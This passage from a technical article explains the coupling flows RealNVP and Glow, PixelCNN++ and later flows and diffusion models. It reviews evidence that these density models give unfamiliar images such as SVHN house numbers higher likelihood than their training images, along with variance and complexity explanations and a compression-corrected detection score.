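Here P is a fixed reordering, L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal, and U is upper triangular with zeros on its diagonal. The determinant again depends only on diagonal entries, so log |det W| is the sum of log |sⱼ|, which takes only c operations. The reduction in computation grows with the number of channels, but it made little difference to running time in Glow's experiments.

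Glow also drops RealNVP's checkerboard pattern and splits only by channel. It initializes the last layer of each coupling network to zero, so every coupling layer starts by returning its input unchanged. Kingma and Dhariwal found this helped them train very deep models.

The volume terms of actnorm and the 1 × 1 convolution depend on trained parameters and the grid size, but not on the image. Within these steps, only the scales of the affine coupling layers make the volume term differ between images. If Glow uses additive coupling instead, its volume term is the same for all images, so their ranking depends only on the Gaussian term. This constant-volume version is easier to analyse mathematically.

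Kingma and Dhariwal used affine coupling for their likelihood results and additive coupling for their demonstration model, which could generate a 256 × 256 pixel celebrity face in about 130 milliseconds on one graphics card. They reduced the standard deviation of z to 0.7 when sampling, because samples at the full standard deviation looked noisy, possibly because the model overestimated the entropy of the data. They could also add a smile to a photographed face by moving its z along the difference between the average z of smiling and unsmiling faces.

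### Scores and where the gains came from

The table gives bits per dimension for the two flows, as Kingma and Dhariwal reported them. LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes.

| Test images | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.49 | 3.35 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 4.28 | 4.09 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.98 | 3.81 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 2.72 | 2.38 |
| LSUN towers | 2.81 | 2.46 |
| LSUN churches | 3.08 | 2.67 |

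Over a whole 32 × 32 image, Glow's advantage over RealNVP is about 430 bits on CIFAR-10 and 580 on ImageNet. RealNVP overfitted very little, scoring 4.26 bits per dimension on the 32 × 32 ImageNet training images and 4.28 on the validation images.

This comparison cannot show which of Glow's changes helped, because Glow also has many more coupling layers. To isolate the effect of channel reshuffling, Kingma and Dhariwal separately compared reversal, a fixed random order and the learned 1 × 1 convolution on CIFAR-10. They tested each with additive and with affine coupling and averaged over three training runs. The learned convolution reached the best likelihood and converged fastest with both kinds of coupling, while adding 0.2% more parameters and about 7% to the training time. Affine coupling converged faster than additive coupling.

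The benefit seems to depend on the rest of the network. In *Jet*, Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen (2024) built a coupling flow in which transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, compute the scales and shifts. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 it scored 3.720 with neither actnorm nor learned channel mixing, 3.727 with actnorm alone, 3.741 with mixing alone and 3.733 with both. The differences are small, but the version with neither scored best. Jet also omits factoring out. Like Glow, it starts every coupling layer as the identity, and Kolesnikov and colleagues say this is why they did not need actnorm.

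In Jet's tests, splitting only by position, as a checkerboard does, gave the worst results, between 3.79 and 3.84. Splitting only by channel was competitive, and four channel splits for every spatial one gave the best score, 3.72. Dropping the checkerboard therefore seems to have hurt Glow little, if at all, although Jet's channels hold the pixels of a small patch and so differ somewhat from Glow's.

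### The three models compared

| | PixelCNN++ | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for a stored image | exact probability | lower bound from a density | lower bound from a density |
| What each prediction uses | all earlier pixels | the fixed half of the values, in each layer | the fixed half of the values, in each layer |
| How it divides the values | reading order | checkerboard, then channels | channels, after learned mixing |
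| Passes to score an image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes to generate a 32 × 32 image | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 | 2.92 | 3.49 | 3.35 |

Papamakarios and colleagues show that a coupling layer is a restricted autoregressive step. In an unrestricted step, the scale and shift of each value can depend on every earlier value. A coupling layer leaves the first half of the values unchanged, and the scale and shift of each value in the second half depend only on the first half. This restriction makes generation fast, since the program can compute the whole second half at once, but it also makes each layer weaker, so flows need many layers.

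Stacking layers can overcome the limits of a single layer. Papamakarios and colleagues give an example with two numbers, in which x₂ is Gaussian and x₁ is Gaussian around x₂²/4. A model that predicts x₂ first and then x₁ can represent this distribution perfectly. A single layer that predicts x₁ first fails, because a given x₁ may go with either a positive or a negative x₂, and a Gaussian cannot have two peaks. A stack of five layers that also predict x₁ first learned the distribution.

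Nielsen and Winther's flow form of PixelCNN++ has a single layer. For each colour value, the map f is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of falling below a given brightness. The target distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 instead of Gaussian. f maps each whole number's range of brightnesses to an interval, and the length of that interval is the number's probability. In the earlier example with true value 128, centre 127.3 and width 2, f maps the range from 127.5 to 128.5 to the interval from 0.525 to 0.646, so the probability is 0.121.

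PixelCNN++ maps the unit cube of noisy versions of an image to a smaller rectangular box, whose volume is the exact probability of the image. The cube becomes a box because PixelCNN++ bases its predictions on whole-number pixels, so every point in the cube gets the same centres and widths. RealNVP and Glow compute scales and shifts from the noisy values. This bends the cube into a shape whose probability is hard to calculate, so they need the dequantization bound.

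Since PixelCNN++ is a flow, it can serve as a layer in a larger flow. Nielsen and Winther combined it with a Glow-like stack of coupling layers and reached 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. This was the best result at the time for a flow trained with dequantization, but no better than PixelCNN++ alone. They also used PixelCNN++ as a flow to blend pairs of test images gradually into each other, and several of the intermediate images lacked overall coherence.

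### Later flows and diffusion models

Interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022, when diffusion models and transformer-based generators produced better pictures, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field. TarFlow, which Zhai and colleagues at Apple introduced in December 2024, revived interest in flows. It cuts an image into small patches. In each block of the model, a transformer computes the scale and shift for each patch from all the patches before it, and the next block goes through the patches in the opposite order. With eight such blocks, TarFlow reached 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet at 64 × 64, which the table compares with results from other models.

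| Model | Year | Type | Bits per dimension, ImageNet 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | 2016 | Coupling flow | 3.98 |
| Glow | 2018 | Coupling flow | 3.81 |
| Flow++ | 2019 | Coupling flow | 3.69 |
| Jet | 2024 | Coupling flow with transformers | 3.66 |
| TarFlow | 2024 | Autoregressive flow with transformers | 2.99 |
| Wavelet diffusion | 2025 | Diffusion | 2.95 |
| Warm-start diffusion | 2025 | Diffusion | 2.91 |

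TarFlow's lead over Glow is about 10,000 bits per image. Its transformers alone cannot explain this, since Jet also has transformers and gains much less. Zhai and colleagues compared the sample quality of TarFlow variants using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The standard model scored 25.3. Replacing its autoregressive steps with channel coupling worsened the score to 50.3, and removing the learned scales, as in an additive flow, worsened it to 81.5.

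The version of TarFlow that reached 2.99 was trained with ordinary dequantization noise. When Zhai and colleagues tried to generate images from a model trained that way, they ran into constant numerical problems and got nothing sensible. Their best images came from models trained with Gaussian noise more than 20 times as wide. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* that training with little noise gives samples rich texture but poor overall structure, while more noise improves the structure but blurs the detail. They trained one flow at many noise levels, generated a very noisy image, and then cleaned it up in five to ten steps.

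These newer flows often don't give the density of the stored image. A model trained with strong noise gives the density of noisy images. *SRC-Flow* (2026) recounts that STARFlow, a successor to TarFlow, works on compressed codes from a separate network, so its density applies to the code. STARFlow puts most of its capacity into one deep block and adds a few shallow ones, a design that *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) also adopts. Sampling takes thousands of steps because each patch can be generated only after the one before it. *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) reports similar image quality in a single step.

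Diffusion models now hold most of the likelihood records. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) describes two ways to get a likelihood from them. One is a lower bound that adds up the mismatch at every denoising step. The other replaces the random steps with a smooth, deterministic path from the image to pure noise. This path is invertible, so the likelihood can be computed with a continuous form of the change-of-variables formula, which adds up the stretching along the path.

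Li and colleagues' model first uses a wavelet transform to split an image into coarse and fine parts. The transform does not change volumes, so the likelihood of the parts equals the likelihood of the image. The model reached 2.35 on CIFAR-10, better than the 2.50 in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*. That paper also shows that scores depend on which of two methods is used to shrink ImageNet to 32 × 32. One earlier diffusion method scored 3.69 on the original version but 3.44 on the smoother one. The warm-start model's 3.01 on the smoother version is therefore not directly comparable with Glow's 4.09.

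*Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) also continues the PixelCNN approach, training transformers to predict raw pixels in reading order with the same chain rule. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) points out that figures from such different models are often not on a common scale, so it compares how the models rank the same images.

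## Evidence that unfamiliar images can score higher than the training images

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether density models could detect unfamiliar inputs, as Bishop had proposed. They trained a Glow on CIFAR-10, and it gave much higher likelihood to SVHN test images than to CIFAR-10 test images. A second Glow, trained on FashionMNIST's images of clothes, gave higher likelihood to MNIST's handwritten digits.

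### The first measurements

The CIFAR-10 model was smaller than the original Glow, to fit on one graphics processor. It had 24 coupling layers instead of 96, and no actnorm. It scored 3.464 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.35 for the original, and its samples still looked good. The table adds two models trained on SVHN and MNIST for comparison.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
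|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 | 10,402 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 | 6,319 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 | 2,275 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 | 1,437 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.262 | 989 |

The SVHN test images score 1.075 bits per dimension higher than the CIFAR-10 test images, or about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. The model's training photographs score only 240 bits higher than its test photographs, so overfitting is far too small to account for the result. The MNIST digits score 882 bits higher than the FashionMNIST test images, in images with only about a quarter as many dimensions.

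A few extreme images could distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the scores of individual images. In both experiments, the whole distribution of OOD scores was shifted towards higher likelihood.

Training on house numbers does help a model score house numbers. The Glow trained on SVHN needs about 1,020 fewer bits for an SVHN image than the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. But the difference between the datasets is larger. When each Glow scores the dataset it was trained on, an SVHN image needs about 4,300 fewer bits than a CIFAR-10 image. The extra bits that the CIFAR-10 model needs for unfamiliar SVHN images offset only about a quarter of that difference, so it still needs about 3,300 fewer bits for an SVHN image than for a CIFAR-10 image.

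### Other datasets and the reverse direction

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion with larger and more varied training sets. A Glow trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) than to ImageNet itself. The difference was large for SVHN but modest for the two CIFAR sets.

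Swapping the datasets removed the inversion. A Glow trained on SVHN gave lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gave lower likelihood to clothes than to digits. In both pairs, the same dataset gets the higher likelihood whichever of the two the model was trained on, so the models do not simply give higher likelihood to whatever they were not trained on.

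Flagging images with high likelihood instead of low likelihood therefore does not solve the problem. It would catch most SVHN house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but it would miss nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph with a model trained on SVHN.

Classifiers show a related asymmetry. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Lee and co-authors that unfamiliar inputs are much harder to recognise with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 than with one trained on SVHN.

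### Early stopping, ensembles and other checks

Training the model for too long did not cause the inversion. Nalisnick and colleagues tracked the average likelihood of both datasets throughout training, and SVHN's was higher from start to finish, so stopping early would still have left the datasets in the wrong order.

They also considered that a single trained network might be overconfident. Networks that fit the training images equally well can still disagree about other inputs, so averaging several might lower the likelihood of unfamiliar images. But when they averaged the likelihoods from five Glow models trained from different random starting points, the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN hardly changed.

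However, averaging the likelihoods is a weak remedy. The mean of five likelihoods is at least one fifth of the largest, so the ensemble's log-likelihood is at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits below the highest of the five. Because the gap was 3,300 bits, the ensemble could only have helped if all five models had given house numbers a low likelihood. The experiment does show that the inversion is not an accident of one training run, but it provides little evidence about ensemble scores that penalise disagreement between the models.

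A third check tested whether the inversion depended on how the coupling layers scale values. The published formula for Glow multiplies values by an exponential, which can stretch or shrink them, but Kingma and Dhariwal's code uses a sigmoid, which can only shrink them. The inversion also occurred with the sigmoid and in a constant-volume Glow, even though the volume term had accounted for SVHN's advantage in the ordinary model.

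### Constant and random images

The most extreme case is a constant image, in which every pixel is the same. Other researchers had noticed that generative models often give such inputs their highest likelihood, and Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this for Glow. Their CIFAR-10 model scored a uniform grey image (every value 128) at 0.589 bits per dimension, or about 1,800 bits for the whole image, compared with 10,641 for an average test photograph. The FashionMNIST model scored an entirely black image at 0.339 bits per dimension.

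Random static had the opposite result, scoring 15.773 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 8.686 under the FashionMNIST model. Both scores are worse than the 8 bits of a uniform guess, so the models give static very low likelihood. Static is also the case for which the Neyman–Pearson lemma supports ranking by likelihood alone.

### The evidence for PixelCNN++ and RealNVP

Nalisnick and colleagues also found the inversion in variational autoencoders and in a PixelCNN, for both CIFAR-10 with SVHN and FashionMNIST with MNIST. Their PixelCNN was a Gated PixelCNN, which uses a softmax instead of the logistic mixture in PixelCNN++. They reported that RealNVP behaved the same way as Glow but gave no figures for it.

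Three other groups independently reported much the same result at about the same time, using different code. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little observed that PixelCNN++ could not reliably detect outliers, as did Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. Choi and Jang found that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

A later autoregressive model, the full network of Zhang and colleagues, uses the same logistic mixture as PixelCNN++. It assigns SVHN a log-likelihood about 3,000 bits per image higher than CIFAR-10, close to Glow's gap of 3,300 bits.

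*Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) separately examined the centres and widths of the predictions of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The centres were closer to the true pixel values for SVHN's house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images. The high likelihood of SVHN therefore comes at least partly from more accurate predictions, not only from predictions that are too narrow.

### AUROC from likelihood alone

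AUROC shows how often the detector would rank a pair of images wrongly, which the averages do not. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) later measured it for RealNVP and a Glow of the same size as Nalisnick's in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) measured it for PixelCNN++ in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*. NotMNIST consists of letters in many typefaces.

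| Training images | OOD images | RealNVP | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.155 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | – |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.076 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 | 0.703 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 | – |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.721 | 0.802 | – |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 0.999 | – |
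| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In random pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN house number, a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10 gives the house number the higher likelihood 94 times out of 100. A RealNVP trained on SVHN does so 98 times out of 100, which is the correct ranking for a model trained on house numbers.

RealNVP and Glow give nearly the same results throughout, despite their different designs. The figure for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is less settled. Serrà and colleagues measured 0.083 for both PixelCNN++ and a full-sized Glow with 96 coupling layers. Bergamin and colleagues got 0.155 for a PixelCNN++ they trained themselves and 0.157 for one that another programmer had published. Their own Glow models scored 0.063, which would suggest that PixelCNN++ inverts less strongly than Glow, but the equal scores in Serrà's experiment do not support that.

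The two groups used different numbers of filters in PixelCNN++, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their reference sets also differed, since Serrà and colleagues compared the OOD images with the CIFAR-10 training images and the other group used test images. Training images get slightly higher likelihood, which makes OOD images look more unusual by comparison, so this choice should have raised Serrà's figure rather than lowered it.

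Small changes in training can change these AUROCs. Bergamin and colleagues trained two identical Glow networks on FashionMNIST with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the network's parameters. The two reached almost the same likelihood on test images, 3.02 and 3.04 bits per dimension, but their AUROCs against MNIST were 0.122 and 0.197. A difference of a few hundredths between two published AUROCs is therefore weak evidence about the models. This caution doesn't apply to the contrast between 0.06 and 0.98, which is much larger and appears in every one of these experiments.

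### Which pairs invert

Serrà and colleagues made the widest comparison, scoring eleven other image collections with models trained on CIFAR-10. They resized every image to 32 × 32 pixels and gave greyscale images three identical colour channels.

| OOD images | Content | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.002 |
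| Constant | A single random colour | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 classes | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| TrafficSign | German traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| CelebA | Faces | 0.621 | 0.624 |
| FaceScrub | Faces | 0.646 | 0.643 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs in 200 classes | 0.663 | 0.642 |
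| Noise | Random static | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results fall into three distinct groups. Images from five collections almost always receive higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. These collections contain single-colour images, greyscale drawings and clothes on an empty black background, and house numbers, which often show a few digits on a fairly even surface. Five collections of more detailed colour images score between 0.53 and 0.66, only a little better than guessing. Static is the only collection that likelihood alone separates cleanly from CIFAR-10.

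Similarity of subject does not explain these groups. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so they are not entirely OOD, as Serrà and colleagues acknowledge. Traffic signs and faces have nothing in common with CIFAR-10's ten classes, yet their AUROCs are about the same as those of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Handwritten digits are at least as different from animals and vehicles as traffic signs are, and they get the highest likelihoods of any real images except Omniglot's characters.

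Some of the middle figures overstate how well the detectors work. When Serrà and colleagues ran their Glow detector on CIFAR-10's own test images, the AUROC was 0.564 instead of the ideal 0.5, because the reference set was the training images. The 0.582 for CIFAR-100 is barely higher. PixelCNN++ had less of this problem, with 0.506 for CIFAR-10's test images and 0.526 for CIFAR-100. A detector in this middle range ranks more pairs correctly than wrongly, but it is of little practical use, since even at an AUROC of 0.6 it ranks four pairs in ten wrongly.

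Swapping the training and test datasets does not always turn a correct ranking into an inversion. Models trained on CIFAR-10 give faces slightly lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, and models trained on CelebA give CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood than faces. ImageNet is closer to the SVHN pattern, but milder. Models trained on ImageNet give CIFAR-10 modestly higher likelihood, while models trained on CIFAR-10 give TinyImageNet slightly lower likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a RealNVP on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and found that it gave higher likelihood to both CelebA and SVHN than to ImageNet.

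How researchers prepare the images can determine how well likelihood works for a pair in the middle range. CelebA photographs are 178 × 218 pixels and must be shrunk before a CIFAR-10 model can score them. Bergamin and colleagues noticed that published AUROCs for this pair varied widely, and resized the same faces with three methods of interpolation, the rule for computing each new pixel from the old ones. Bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, gave AUROCs of 0.53 for Glow and 0.70 for PixelCNN++. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies one original pixel and keeps the image sharper, gave 0.94 and 0.93. A result for CIFAR-10 against CelebA therefore means little unless the researchers report how they resized the faces.

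The inversion is much less evident outside images. Kirichenko and colleagues tested RealNVP on two tables of particle physics measurements, each containing two classes of event. They trained on each class in turn and treated the other as OOD. The unfamiliar class had the lower average likelihood in all four cases, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.88.

### Recent measurements

Researchers still treat the inversion as an open problem for flows. Kim and Yoon (2026) reproduced it in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* with a newly trained Glow and with ResFlow, a flow that makes residual networks invertible by limiting how far each layer can stretch its input. Using likelihood alone, models trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC against SVHN of 0.081 for Glow and 0.026 for ResFlow. Training on CIFAR-100 gave 0.094 and 0.028, and training on CelebA gave 0.129 and 0.016. When the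 training set was SVHN, every AUROC for both models was above 0.99.

One of the two original examples did not recur in Kim and Yoon's tests. For models trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, they report an AUROC of 0.736 with Glow and 0.880 with ResFlow, whereas earlier Glow models had scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Kim and Yoon list the pair among the widely recognised failures of likelihood but do not explain why their scores are higher. They enlarged the images from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels and copied the grey channel three times. Either step could have changed the ranking, as could their different network and training settings.

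In Kim and Yoon's table, only three of the ten pairs tested fall below 0.5 with either flow, and the unfamiliar images in all three come from SVHN. They describe the problem more broadly, as one in which most out-of-distribution data receive higher likelihood than the training distribution.

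## The view that the data are the cause

The models give SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, and MNIST higher likelihood than FashionMNIST, whichever dataset of the pair they were trained on. This suggests that the cause is in the images. House numbers and digits are simpler or less varied than photographs and clothes, so perhaps any good density model has to give them higher likelihood. Researchers have measured simplicity by pixel variance, compressed file size and entropy, which sometimes disagree.

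### The two terms of Glow's likelihood

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a Gaussian term and a volume term. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two separately for a Glow model they had trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN images had slightly lower Gaussian terms than CIFAR-10 images, as one would expect, but their volume terms were clearly higher, which gave them the higher log-likelihood overall.

The volume term was already a plausible cause of the high likelihoods. It rewards a flow for stretching space around the training images, which makes the output more sensitive to small changes in the input. Researchers had usually penalised this sensitivity in earlier neural networks, because small changes are often noise.

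To test this suspicion, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a constant-volume Glow, in which the volume term is the same for every image and only the Gaussian term can rank them. SVHN still got higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images, so its advantage had moved from the volume term to the Gaussian term. Splitting the ordinary Glow's likelihood into these two terms therefore shows which term the difference appears in for that network, but not why the difference exists.

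### The variance argument

Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the pixel statistics. The idea is easiest to see with single numbers drawn from two Gaussian sources with mean 0, a wide one with variance 1 and a narrow one with variance 0.25. A Gaussian model is fitted perfectly to each source, and the table gives the average log-density in natural logarithms.

| Model fitted to | Draws from the wide source | Draws from the narrow source |
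|---|---|---|
| Wide source | −1.42 | −1.04 |
| Narrow source | −2.23 | −0.73 |

Samples from the narrow source get higher likelihood under both models, just as SVHN images do under Glow. They fall near the centre of the wide model, where its density is highest. Each model matches its own source exactly, so neither is defective.

To extend this to images, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood around a central image x₀ by a second-order expansion:

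log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g · (x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the slope of the log-likelihood at x₀, and H is its curvature, a matrix of second derivatives. They averaged this over SVHN and over CIFAR-10 and subtracted. The constant term cancels. If both datasets have the same average image and x₀ is that image, the slope term vanishes too, which leaves

average for SVHN − average for CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)].

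Σ is a dataset's covariance matrix, which records how much each colour value varies and how the values vary together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Where the log-likelihood curves downwards, a dataset that varies less around x₀ has a higher average log-likelihood.

For the constant-volume Glow, the curvature comes only from the Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, measured the variance at each position, and summed the variances over all positions for each colour channel.

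| Colour channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 59.2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 53.6 | 68.1 | 14.5 |

In the first channel, these totals correspond to a typical spread of about 56 brightness levels for SVHN and 63 for CIFAR-10. The predicted advantage of SVHN is

(1/2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²),

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian that the flow maps images to, and each α depends on the weights of the 1 × 1 convolutions. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts an advantage for SVHN whatever the weights. This fits the finding that neither longer training nor averaging five networks removed the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. ImageNet has the largest variance of their colour datasets, which agrees with the higher likelihood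 that an ImageNet-trained Glow gave to both SVHN and the CIFAR datasets.

If this argument is right, moving every pixel value closer to the middle value of 128 should also raise the likelihood, because it makes images greyer and shrinks the variance of the dataset. In a direct test, it did so for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### What variance leaves out

The calculation is approximate. Its second-order expansion is accurate only near x₀, and most images lie far from the average image, which is a blur. The two datasets' means are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 brightness levels at some positions. The formula applies only to constant-volume flows, which excludes RealNVP and the ordinary Glow. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) also objects that the calculation implicitly assumes the Gaussian and volume terms stay consistent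 from one dataset to another, when both differ considerably.

The derivation also treats the shift in each coupling layer as a constant, although the network computes it from the other half of the values. With constant shifts, the flow would be a linear map and its density a multivariate Gaussian. The derivation therefore proves that SVHN gets the higher likelihood for any weights under this Gaussian, and the result holds only approximately for the trained network.

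A more serious omission is the relation between neighbouring pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues assume diagonal covariance matrices, so the pixels vary independently. In real images, neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and both PixelCNN++ and the flows get much of their likelihood from predicting one pixel from another.

In the single-colour images and the random static used by Serrà and colleagues, the values at any single position are spread evenly from 0 to 255, so the two datasets have identical means and variances. With values scaled to between 0 and 1, the variances would add up to about 85 per channel, higher than for CIFAR-10. If variance alone determined likelihood, the two datasets would therefore have equal likelihood, lower than CIFAR-10's. But a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave the single-colour images the highest average likelihood of all the datasets tested and static the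 lowest. This Glow used affine coupling, so the result tests variance as a general explanation, not the formula for constant-volume flows.

The greying test cannot separate the effect of variance from that of predictability either. Halving every pixel's distance from 128 also halves the differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes each pixel easier to predict.

### Compressed size as a measure of simplicity

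Serrà and colleagues proposed complexity as the cause. They first ranked twelve datasets by the likelihood that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave them. The table gives the average log-likelihoods per colour value for PixelCNN++. The last column gives the AUROC of a detector that does not use the model and flags images with large PNG files.

| Images scored | Average log-likelihood | AUROC from file size alone |
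|---|---|---|
| Constant (single colours) | −0.25 | 0.000 |
| Omniglot | −0.43 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | −0.55 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST | −0.83 | 0.003 |
| SVHN | −1.19 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10, test | −2.21 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.27 | 0.483 |
| CelebA | −2.42 | 0.414 |
| FaceScrub | −2.43 | 0.452 |
| TinyImageNet | −2.51 | 0.548 |
| TrafficSign | −2.51 | 0.356 |
| Noise (static) | −8.22 | 1.000 |

The unit of the log-likelihoods is uncertain. If they were in bits, the score of 2.21 on CIFAR-10 would be better than the 2.35 that Li and colleagues reached in 2025 with a much stronger model. Whatever the unit, the datasets fall in the same order, from plain images to busy ones.

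In a more controlled test, Serrà and colleagues started with static and simplified it in steps. They divided each image into square blocks and replaced each block with its average colour, increasing the block width from 1 pixel to 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32, which leaves the whole image one colour. The likelihood rose at every step. They attributed the rise to lower complexity, because only the block size had changed. But averaging random values also brings the result closer to mid-grey. With blocks 4 pixels wide, the typical spread of brightness falls from about 74 levels to 18, so the experiment reduces variance as well as complexity. The single-colour dataset is better evidence for the effect of complexity, because its colours cover the full range.

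Serrà and colleagues measured an image's complexity by the size of its losslessly compressed file, using three formats, PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF. Ideally they would have used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image, but no algorithm can compute it in general. The compressed file size gives an upper limit on it. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation, so file size accounts for 81% to 92% of the variation in log-likelihood. For models trained on FashionMNIST, the correlation was weaker, between −0.75 and −0.78, and file size accounts for only about 60% of the variation.

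The AUROCs in the table are stronger evidence. PNG was not designed for CIFAR-10 or any similar collection of photographs, yet its file sizes rank SVHN against CIFAR-10 almost exactly as the two trained models do, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083. But file size does not reproduce every result. Traffic signs (AUROC 0.356) and CelebA faces (0.414) compress better than CIFAR-10 images, yet both models give them lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of about 0.6. The models have therefore learned something about CIFAR-10 that is not built into PNG, but its effect is small.

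These correlations pool very different datasets, and extremes such as static and single colours can make a correlation look stronger than it is among ordinary photographs. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* avoids this problem by comparing images within the CIFAR-10 test set. It ranks the images by likelihood and by JPEG file size, then calculates how well the two rankings agree, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The agreement was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence. Simple photographs therefore tend to get higher likelihoods than busy ones even when all of them are in-distribution.

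The agreement depends on the measure of simplicity. When the paper used the total difference between neighbouring greyscale pixels instead of file size, the figure for PixelCNN++ fell to 0.55, while iGPT's stayed at 0.73. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias towards simple images in rectified flows, which generate images by following a learned path from noise.

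### Subtracting the compressed size

If complexity causes the inversion, removing its contribution should reveal how unfamiliar an image is. Serrà and colleagues therefore defined a new score:

S(x) = bits per dimension under the model − bits per dimension of the compressed file.

A higher S means a more unusual image. Suppose a photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 as a compressed file, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 3.0. Likelihood alone ranks the photograph as more unusual. Subtracting the compressed size from the model's figure gives an S of −1.6 for the photograph and −0.6 for the house number, which ranks the house number as more unusual because the model saves fewer bits on it.

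A file of b bits corresponds to a probability of 2 to the power −b, so a compressor is in effect a general-purpose density model. S is the logarithm of the ratio of the compressor's probability for an image to the trained model's, so it is positive when the compressor predicts the image better. The table gives the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| OOD images | S with Glow | S with PixelCNN++ |
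|---|---|---|
| Constant, Omniglot, MNIST, FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| TrafficSign | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| FaceScrub | 0.859 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.736 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.716 | 0.589 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

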